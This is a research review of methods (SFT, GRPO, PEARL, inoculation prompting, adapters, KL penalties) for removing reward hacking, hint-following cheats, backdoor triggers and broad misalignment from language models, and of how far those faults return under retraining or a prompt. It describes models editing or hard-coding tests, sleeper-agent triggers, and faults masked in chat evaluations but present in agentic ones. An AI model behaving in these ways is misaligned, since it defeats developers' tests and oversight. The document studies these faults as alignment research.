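SFT on honest answers pushes weakly against cheating only when cheating is rare, whereas plain reward training also pushes weakly when the model cheats almost every time. Suppose a single number θ sets the probability of cheating, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With rewards of +1 for honesty and −1 for cheating, the expected reward is 1 − 2p, and its slope with respect to θ is −2p(1 − p). SFT minimises −log(1 − p), whose slope is p. When the model cheats 99% of the time, plain reward training pushes θ down with a strength of 0.02 and SFT with 0.99, about fifty times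 as much. When it cheats 1% of the time, the strengths are 0.02 and 0.01. GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which strengthens the push from groups with mixed rewards. A group whose rewards are all the same still produces no push.

### Training from a bad beginning

An older finding suggested a way to preserve the training signal. Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training was often shallow because it mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model that reliably refused a harmful request might still comply if someone supplied the opening words of the answer. Training that samples only complete answers from a well-behaved model will rarely include the middle of a harmful one, so the model has little chance to learn how to recover from that point.

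He and colleagues' method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), starts some attempts in the middle of a bad answer:

1. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training prompt from the faulty model and keep those that show the fault.
2. They may give the model a short round of SFT on good answers, as a warm-up.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times from scratch. It also continues several times from each of two saved bad answers, which the software cuts off at random points.
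4. The reward depends only on what the model adds. GRPO's formula compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, and groups with equal rewards drop out.
5. The update changes the probabilities of the added tokens only, so the model doesn't learn to write the bad beginning.

For the coding agent, a bad beginning might be a transcript where it has already opened the test file to rewrite a failing test. Training would reward it for leaving the test alone and fixing the function. If the agent cheated on 1% of fresh attempts but 50% of attempts from this point, groups of four attempts would give a training signal 4% of the time from a fresh start and 88% from the bad beginning.

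### How long the hint-following stayed away

The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The rates for treated models are averages over three training runs.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After benign retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| SFT from bad beginnings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
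| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it was trained to cheat. SFT later lowered the rate to 5.9%, so it taught the model a restraint that the original lacked. The rate rose to 11.1% after benign retraining, which may mean that some of this restraint wore off rather than that the implanted cheating came back. After training on 2,000 cheating examples, the SFT and GRPO models cheated more than the original model, while the PEARL model still cheated less.

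The rates are based on fairly few questions. Of the 200 on the test, the treated models got about 115 right without a hint, so PEARL's 2.0% is about two switched answers per run and SFT's 5.9% is about seven. To infer from the rebound how much of the old disposition survived, we would also need to know how fast the original model would learn from the same examples.

One version of SFT also used bad beginnings, each followed by a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer for the model to imitate. It did no better than ordinary SFT after harmful retraining, so bad beginnings alone don't explain PEARL's advantage. Practice at recovering on its own seems to have helped the model more than imitating a written recovery.

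But the table's comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair, because PEARL samples three times as many answers per prompt. When He and colleagues doubled GRPO's group size from four answers to eight, GRPO's exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples was "over 20%", apparently much closer to PEARL's 21.8%.

PEARL ignores wrong answers other than the planted one, while GRPO gives them a reward of −0.2. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, GRPO gives the other wrong answer a score of about +1.7, so it can teach the model to make different mistakes.

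This may have contributed to GRPO's failure on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate after training was 74.8%, slightly above the untreated model's 71.9%, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of useful contrast within groups. Adding an SFT warm-up lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy was still only 40.8%. PEARL, without a warm-up, reached an exploit rate of 1.6% and an accuracy of 49.7%.

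The effect of SFT lasted longest on Qwen3-4B. The SFT model's exploit rate was 3.9% immediately after treatment, and after further training on 500 cheating examples it matched the PEARL model's at about 7.5%. After 2,000 examples, the SFT model cheated less than the PEARL model. He et al. suggest that SFT benefited from training data aimed directly at the hints. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same data on GPT-OSS-20B, where its effect lasted less well than PEARL's.

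### How long the broad misalignment stayed away

He et al. used GPT-OSS-20B for most of their tests of broad misalignment because training on insecure code barely misaligned Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never treated | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT on general safety data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
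| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4% | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| GRPO after a warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after a warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The top row appears to show the original model, which had not previously been misaligned, after training on the same insecure code. All the treated models in the table ended up less misaligned than this one. The treatments had evidently made the models resist harmful training, but this resistance could have masked some remaining misalignment from before treatment.

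OpenAI found that a few examples of secure code can realign a model, but harmful retraining can partly undo the effect. In this study, 6,000 such examples lowered misalignment from 29.5% to 4.6%, and harmful retraining then raised it to 16.8%.

The SFT warm-up made both PEARL and GRPO less effective on this fault, and PEARL's lead is smaller without it. Without the warm-up, GRPO with eight answers per prompt had a misalignment rate of 0.25% at first and 3.2% after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples. When GRPO used 24 answers per prompt, as PEARL did, its final rate was 1.5%, compared with PEARL's 0.12%. Most of the durability therefore came from reinforcement learning on general safety prompts, and PEARL's bad beginnings improved it further.

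GPT-4o-mini provided both the training reward and the test scores, so PEARL's results might have depended on using the same judge for both. PEARL was still the most durable method when three other models did the judging. On 48 new questions, PEARL's rate after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples was 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for GRPO and 10.4% for SFT.

Benign retraining did not revive the broad fault. After SFT, it even reduced misaligned answers from 3.6% to 0.9%.

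Ji and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuned models resist moving away from their pretrained behaviour and return towards it under further training, because pretraining uses so much more data. The retraining results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this tendency, called elasticity. Hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B did move back towards its original rate after benign retraining. But in the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to fix, the same retraining lowered the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, far below the original 19.8%. The content of the new data seems to matter more here than a general pull towards the starting state.

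### An ongoing study in which SFT did best

An ongoing, unreviewed study that shares an author with the PEARL paper gives a very different ranking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints in grading code, metadata or a supposed expert's opinion. They then tried to stop the behaviour using the same kinds of questions, paired with correct answers.

SFT lowered the exploit rate by an average of 83 percentage points. GRPO and PPO, an older policy-gradient method, averaged a 13-point reduction, though individual results ranged from 0 to 98. DPO lowered the rate by an average of 1 point in eight of its nine settings and by 68 points in the other.

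According to the training logs, GRPO and PPO failed because all the answers to each prompt earned the same reward in every failing run, so the model was not updated. The researchers also tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, but even at the highest setting, Qwen3-4B cheated in all eight answers to each of 30 prompts.

Chance probably explains why the results were so often all or nothing. On the grading-code hints, GRPO lowered Llama's exploit rate by 77 and 82 points in two runs and by 0 in a third. The model changes only if an honest answer happens to appear. GRPO then reinforces that answer strongly, which makes further honest answers and mixed groups more likely.

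In another experiment, training at a high temperature succeeded with groups of eight answers but failed with groups of 16. Luck in individual runs seems a better explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the extra answers diluted the signal, because larger groups are more likely to contain a mixture of answers, which should help training.

DPO failed for a different reason. Its training signal weakens once the preferred answer in each pair scores far enough above the rejected one, and a model can reach that point on the training pairs but still cheat when it writes its own answers.

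Further benign training generally did not bring the behaviour back. Further SFT lowered the average exploit rate after every treatment, including from 88.7% to 36.1% in models that DPO had failed to fix. Further GRPO lowered the rate or had little effect, while further DPO raised it by about 3 to 7 points on average.

The result for DPO on GPT-OSS-20B was much worse. DPO had lowered metadata-following to 31.0%, its only substantial success, but a further round of benign DPO raised it to 90.5%, roughly the model's rate before anyone trained it to cheat (88.5%).

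### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

The ongoing study's two smaller models cheated on 100% of hinted questions after training, while He and colleagues' model organisms had exploit rates of about 70%. If a model cheats 70% of the time on every prompt, about three quarters of its groups of four contain both cheating and non-cheating answers, compared with none if it always cheats. A developer could therefore make either SFT or GRPO rank higher by choosing how thoroughly to train in the cheating.

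The ranking also depends on how well the treatment data fits the fault. SFT did best when developers knew what the hints looked like and could write correct answers to similar questions. For the broad fault, He and colleagues had no such examples, and GRPO did better than SFT both immediately and after retraining. The ongoing study lists this as a limitation, because all its treatments relied on knowing what the researchers had implanted.

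Finally, reactivation differs between the studies. He and colleagues trained their models to cheat again, while the ongoing study used only training that a developer might do for ordinary reasons. Its "benign" SFT also used multiple-choice questions similar to those on which the model had cheated, so it may have acted as extra treatment. The maths and coding problems that He and colleagues used were less similar to the tasks on which their models had cheated, and training on them slightly raised GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate. Suppression can survive ordinary updates but not an attempt to restore the behaviour, so the studies agree more than their rankings suggest.

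### Does a normal rate mean the behaviour is gone?

The ongoing study claims that SFT erased the cheating. After SFT, average exploit rates for the three kinds of hint were 26% to 34%, statistically indistinguishable from the 33% to 44% in models that had never learned to cheat.

A treated model can match a clean model's exploit rate without having lost its disposition to cheat. For example, the treatment might lower any model's rate by 15 points by teaching it to resist hints, while a surviving disposition to cheat raises the rate by 15. A better comparison would be a clean model given the same treatment, but the closest one in the study is a clean model given ordinary SFT. It followed grading-code hints 27.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the treated cheater. The runs vary too much to tell whether there is a real difference, and there are too few of them to rule one out.

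The baseline is unclear, because elsewhere the study reports cheating rates of only 13% to 25% for its two smaller models before any training. If those figures are the baseline, some treated models would still cheat more than they originally did.

SFT did not return GPT-OSS-20B to its starting state. Its exploit rate for grading-code hints was 91.5% originally, 98.5% after it was trained to cheat and 9.5% after SFT. As in He and colleagues' experiment, the treatment taught the model restraint it had not shown originally. Harmful retraining undid that restraint in He and colleagues' SFT model, but the ongoing study did not test harmful retraining.

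### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

Developers who find the training examples behind a fault could delete them and retrain the model. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chats. Training on this mixture made the model broadly misaligned, and it gave harmful answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions.

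Epifano then picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another model replace each with a correct answer to the same question.

| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting bad examples had a small built-in advantage over deleting them. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so after a deletion it trained on the remaining examples more often. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples reduced the model's exposure to bad advice by only about 14%, while correcting a quarter reduced it by 25%. This can't explain most of the difference, because deleting half the bad examples reduced exposure by a third and still left the model more misaligned than correcting a quarter did.

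The improvement seems to come from the correct content. Misalignment did not fall when another model reworded 10% of the bad answers but kept the bad advice. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered misalignment to 23.1%, a drop about half as large as the one from correcting the original answers.

Epifano found a similar pattern for reward hacking. A model trained on examples of hacking scored 63.5 on a 100-point scale of how much it hacked, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the examples had no effect, but replacing them with honest solutions lowered the score by 21 points, just short of the 21.3-point threshold Epifano had set in advance for a clear result.

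Corrections also worked on models that were already misaligned. Training the medical models for 107 more steps on corrected answers lowered misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, while ordinary chats lowered it only to 14.9%. Developers may therefore not need to find the original bad examples if they can write good ones in the same field. Epifano did not test whether this repair survives further training, or whether the misalignment returns on prompts that resemble the bad examples, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

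Preliminary experiments in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggest that replacing training answers linked to an unwanted trait suppresses it better than deleting them. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a more capable Gemini model. It picked up that model's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the answers that mentioned dates, about 7% of the total, with answers from other models removed the date trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced or deleted role-play answers.

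The researchers suggest that when they delete the obvious examples of a behaviour, the model still learns it from related behaviour in the remaining answers. This is a problem for developers who filter test edits out of a coding agent's training data, because the agent may learn to cheat from any milder shortcuts left in the other transcripts. Transcripts of honest repairs would teach it what to do instead.

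### Hacking after training on other subjects

Developers might also hope that enough training on other subjects will remove an unwanted behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from two models that Redwood Research had trained by reward to hack coding tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 20 million tokens of invented documents about coding style, such as whether graders or users preferred a certain kind of loop. The documents mentioned graders but none of the hacks the models had learned.

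They then gave the models tasks with two contradictory tests, so no honest solution could pass both. The table compares each hacking model after document training with its unmodified counterpart.

| Model | Edits the test file | Passes the impossible test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 0% | lower than the hacking model |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 13% | higher than the unmodified model |
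| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 2% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 2% | 39% |

After the document training, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b edited the tests no more often than the unmodified model. But it was still much more likely than the unmodified model to pass the impossible test, usually by hard-coding the expected answer. A developer who counted only test edits might have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the hacking. Unrelated training can evidently change how often a particular hack appears while leaving reward hacking in place.

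### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

These experiments used deliberately damaged models. To find out which stage of training matters in ordinary models, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training.

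The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of misalignment, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. They also cheated at similar rates when asked to speed up an algorithm that a script would time. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT, which makes SFT a promising place to intervene. They describe the result as informal and say it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

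Commenters on Google DeepMind's post offered other explanations. Gemini's reinforcement learning may have done little for safety, or the tests may have missed the properties it changed.

The second possibility is plausible because Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would earn reward, a change that measuring a single behaviour rate could easily miss. They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what graders reward, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that graders reward finishing the task, but only 9% when taught that they reward honesty. For an early checkpoint,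 the rates were 40% and 24%.

Gemini's reinforcement learning may not have had this effect, but comparing average rates of cheating or misalignment wouldn't show whether it did. The Gemini team also didn't retrain the two versions on harmful data, so its results don't show whether reinforcement learning made good behaviour more durable, as it made the broad fault more durable in He and colleagues' experiments.

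## Can a prompt restore a suppressed behaviour, or hold down a rewarded one?

A prompt does not change a model's weights, but it is part of the input the model responds to, so a few words can bring back a behaviour that training had made rare. Developers also use prompts to discourage behaviour that training rewarded.

### Sleeper agents

The first studies of restoration used behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when the prompt contained a trigger. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues, summarising this work, report that the triggered behaviour could survive all three.

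Ordinary safety training has little effect on such a behaviour because the behaviour doesn't appear without the trigger, and neither a penalty nor SFT on good answers does much to reduce one that is already rare.

Later work suggests that removing a backdoor might also damage an ability developers want to keep. Lasnier and colleagues studied models that switch language when they encounter a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues report that the trigger activated many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the models normally use to represent their output language.

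But a planted trigger doesn't always confine a behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with the same trigger in every system prompt. When the trigger was a six-digit number, the model gave misaligned answers to 57% of general questions with the trigger and 49% with other prompts. When the trigger was an unusual persona, the rates were 67% and 28%. Misaligned answers this frequent without the trigger would show up in an ordinary evaluation, so developers could at least train against them.

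### Chat training after reward hacking

A similar split can arise when nobody plants a trigger. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training pipeline and had also become misaligned in other ways. They trained these models with RLHF on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks.

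The 70% is the share of the earlier misalignment that remained on the test where the most remained. Even so, a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have found nothing wrong. The safety training had changed the model's behaviour on prompts like those used in that training, but left much of it unchanged on other prompts.

### Cues from the training data

Dubiński and colleagues looked for smaller cues with the same effect. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rates for two other questions with a maritime theme were 4.3% and 1.4%.

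A small share of harmless data can hide a fault. In the earlier mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, GPT-4o still looked well behaved on the standard questions when only 10% of the data was harmless, but it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when asked for a Python string.

Training on harmless conversations afterwards reduced misalignment much more than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, so some of the misalignment still depended on context, but very little was left. This is weaker evidence of renewal than the mixing experiments provide, and much weaker evidence than the renewal seen in deep Q-learning agents.

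The cues in these experiments asked for nothing harmful, so they probably did not restore the behaviour simply by requesting it. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. A model trained on secure code, which served as a direct control, stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

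### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies in Countdown-Code, deliberately makes an unwanted behaviour depend on a prompt. Developers ask for the behaviour only during training, so that the model learns to do it when asked rather than by default.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

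They also trained models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking and statements of odd artistic taste, all of which can cause broad misalignment. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment, which is the trait the instruction describes. The models still showed the narrow traits, so the one trained on insecure code continued to write it.

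Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) targeted the hack itself in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Some training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. When evaluated without this request, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every solution it was trained on was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well, so a change of prompt between training and use doesn't explain the result.

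### Why inoculation might work

Both groups think that the instruction reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour, because a prompt that asks for a hack makes the model more likely to produce one even before it is trained on the example.

As a simplified illustration, suppose the log-odds of a hack, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of a general tendency and a contribution from the prompt. The general tendency starts at −5, which gives a 0.7% chance of hacking. An instruction to hack adds 5, which raises the chance to 50%. Training then continues until the model hacks 95% of the time on its training prompts, which requires log-odds of about 2.9.

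With ordinary prompts, training has to raise the general tendency from −5 to 2.9, but with the instruction it only has to raise the total from 0 to 2.9. If training changes the general tendency and the instruction's contribution equally fast, each rises by about 1.5. The last column assumes a different prompt that contributes half as much as the instruction because it shares some of the instruction's features.

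| Training on hacks | Hacks with no instruction | Hacks with the instruction | Hacks with a partly similar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 50% | 8% |
| With ordinary prompts | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| With the instruction | 2.9% | 95% | 43% |

Training assigns part of the credit for the hack to the instruction, much as part of the credit went to the context in the Rescorla-Wagner example. After training, the model rarely hacks without the instruction and almost always hacks with it. The calculation also predicts that the model will hack far more often than it did before training when given prompts that resemble the instruction.

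Experiments support parts of this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the fault before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

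The result for Qwen-2-7B is harder to explain, because none of the instructions made the model hack before training, yet they still inoculated it. Perhaps they made hacks more likely, but not common enough to appear in a sample. The wording also matters in ways the theory doesn't predict. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

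### The behaviour remains available

If inoculation ties a fault to a prompt, the right prompt should bring the fault back. Tan and colleagues found that even a short statement about writing code could do this, making inoculated models broadly misaligned. Their paper gives the statement as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models followed requests for the fault more readily than models trained without inoculation.

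More surprising prompts can work too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, when a later question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it did so in no more than 1% of answers in most runs.

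When the researchers put the instruction back, the persona appeared in close to 100% of answers, far more often than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers in some runs and none in others. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. But with a second inoculation prompt, only close variants restored the persona, so the range of triggers depends heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording.

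The effect was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or when the training answers included written reasoning. The researchers taught GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. The inoculation prompt later brought out broad misalignment 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on its own answers, similar or opposite prompts had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 6.3% after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with it.

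Reinforcement learning normally trains on the model's own attempts, often with reasoning, so it may produce fewer of these triggers. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how much misalignment a prompt could restore. The reduction was also in the broader misalignment that hacking causes, and the models could still learn to hack.

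*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the misalignment from reward hacking and its reduction by inoculation, in an open-source environment with four or five training runs per condition. The researchers also tried replacing the prompt with a belief, which they taught the model through invented documents. The model appeared to hold the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned, so the stated belief did not substitute for an instruction present during training.

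### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

An inoculation prompt works poorly if the model can't or won't follow it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train this adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model. Next, they train a second adapter on the intended task, using data that also contain the trait. Since the first adapter already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

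This resembles the removable part in Ward and colleagues' gradient routing, but it doesn't need a monitor to sort the training examples. It does need separate examples of the trait, so developers have to know what they want to exclude.

In one test, developers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know, wanting it to learn to speak French without learning the cipher. A prompt couldn't make the model use the cipher before training, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

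The simplest version left fewer and weaker surprising triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also suppressed more of the desired trait. Two other versions kept more of that trait but left more triggers. The average advantage over other methods is uncertain because results varied widely across the nine test cases.

### A ban on hacking after GRPO

A prompt can also reduce a trained behaviour substantially without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate to 26%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

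To test a behaviour learned by reward, they then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using the same rewards and replaceable test function as Wong and colleagues. The training prompt described the model as an expert programmer and asked for correct code. After 200 updates, they tested the model with that prompt, with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant", and with a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not to "resort to reward hacking".

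| Training | Hacks, programmer prompt | Hacks, no system prompt | Hacks, helpful assistant | Hacks, ban | Accuracy across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37–43% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% | 43–45% |
| GRPO with an inoculation prompt | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 38–40% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39–42% |
| GRPO with Zhao and colleagues' penalty | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43–45% |

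The ban did not visibly reduce hacking. Hacking was somewhat more common with the ban than with no system prompt, but the rates varied by several points across the three training runs, so this doesn't show that the ban increased hacking. The measure counted a hack only if the model's solution was also wrong.

Inoculation prompting did poorly here, although it brought hacking below 20% in Countdown-Code. One likely reason is that the prompt explained the loophole to a model that had never used it. The prompt may also have left GRPO few groups containing both hacks and non-hacks to learn from. If the model hacks on 99% of attempts under such a prompt, about 85% of 16-attempt groups contain only hacks, which could help explain why accuracy barely improved.

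### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao and colleagues propose that a language model has a default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the training prompt is further from the default, the behaviour stays more closely tied to that prompt.

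To test this, they trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. Before training, they averaged the activations that each prompt produced and measured how far this average was from the one with no system prompt. After training, they measured the difference between how often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts. This difference tended to be larger when the distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

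They also changed the distance directly by using ordinary web text to train Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they later taught it to reward hack under the mentor prompt, it hacked no more often under that prompt than under others. Without the first step, the hacking rate was 18.5 percentage points higher under the mentor prompt.

These results show that similarity between contexts affects how far a behaviour spreads, but explaining them doesn't require a persona. The distance may simply measure how differently the network processes two prompts. Renewal in the maze agents also depended on how closely one light resembled another.

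The theory led to a penalty called persona-preserving regularization. The model learns from reward under the training prompt, but it also answers problems with no system prompt, and the penalty grows as those answers move away from the original model's. In simplified form, the loss is

L = L_RL(training prompt) + w · KL(new model ‖ original model, no system prompt)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty applies under the training prompt itself, so it also restrains the changes that developers want. This may be why the persona penalty preserved more accuracy. The difference in the table is only a few percentage points on 150 problems, though, and GRPO without any penalty did not improve accuracy at all when there was no system prompt.

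The persona penalty stopped hacking even under the training prompt, where it did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made hacks less likely everywhere, so the model rarely produced one for GRPO to reinforce. The earlier KL formula supports a similar explanation for the ordinary penalty. A hack earns 3 points more than a failed solution that compiles, so with a penalty weight of 0.05 the formula multiplies its odds by e^60. GRPO rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but a fully trained model would probably still hack. The penalties seem to have kept the models from discovering the exploit within 200 updates, which is useful but does not show that they can remove a behaviour the model has already learned.

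With supervised fine-tuning, the persona penalty mostly confined reward hacking to the training prompt. Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack from examples under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it hacked about 69% of the time under both that prompt and others. With the penalty, it hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt and 11% under others. The examples demonstrated hacking, so the model didn't have to discover it.

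For a developer who wants the hacking gone, that is a form of masking. The penalty also made planted backdoors harder to notice. With the six-digit trigger, it cut the rate of misaligned answers under other prompts from 49% to 3%, but raised the rate with the trigger from 57% to 69%. The model trained with the penalty would look much safer in a standard evaluation, although it is more dangerous when the trigger appears.

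### OpenAI's ban on goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded habit in ChatGPT that spread beyond its prompt. It reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. By GPT-5.4, the company had traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

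In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI gave this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, because some of the model's own answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning.

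OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice and prohibited talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

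OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so users can lift the ban in seconds. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the ban worked. PC Gamer mentions one user who said the goblins continued after the update, but one complaint is little evidence of how often they still appeared.

Zhao and colleagues included a similar ban among the prompts they gave to small models trained to mention goblins. Averaged across all prompts except the training prompt, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 39% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 51%. The habit therefore spread beyond the training prompt, but these averages combine the ban with several unrelated prompts, so they don't show how much the ban reduced it.

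### When an instruction changes the choice

A prompt can change an agent's choice by changing the facts the agent uses to make it. If the delivery robot that plans its route were told that the tunnel had closed, it would take the alley without having to resist any habit.

An instruction can instead compete with a tendency that training has already strengthened. Suppose a ban always lowers the log-odds of a hack by 4:

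| Chance of a hack without the ban | Chance with the ban |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The same ban almost eliminates a moderate tendency but barely affects a strong one. Further reward for hacking could therefore make the ban fail even if the model still understands it and gives it the same weight.

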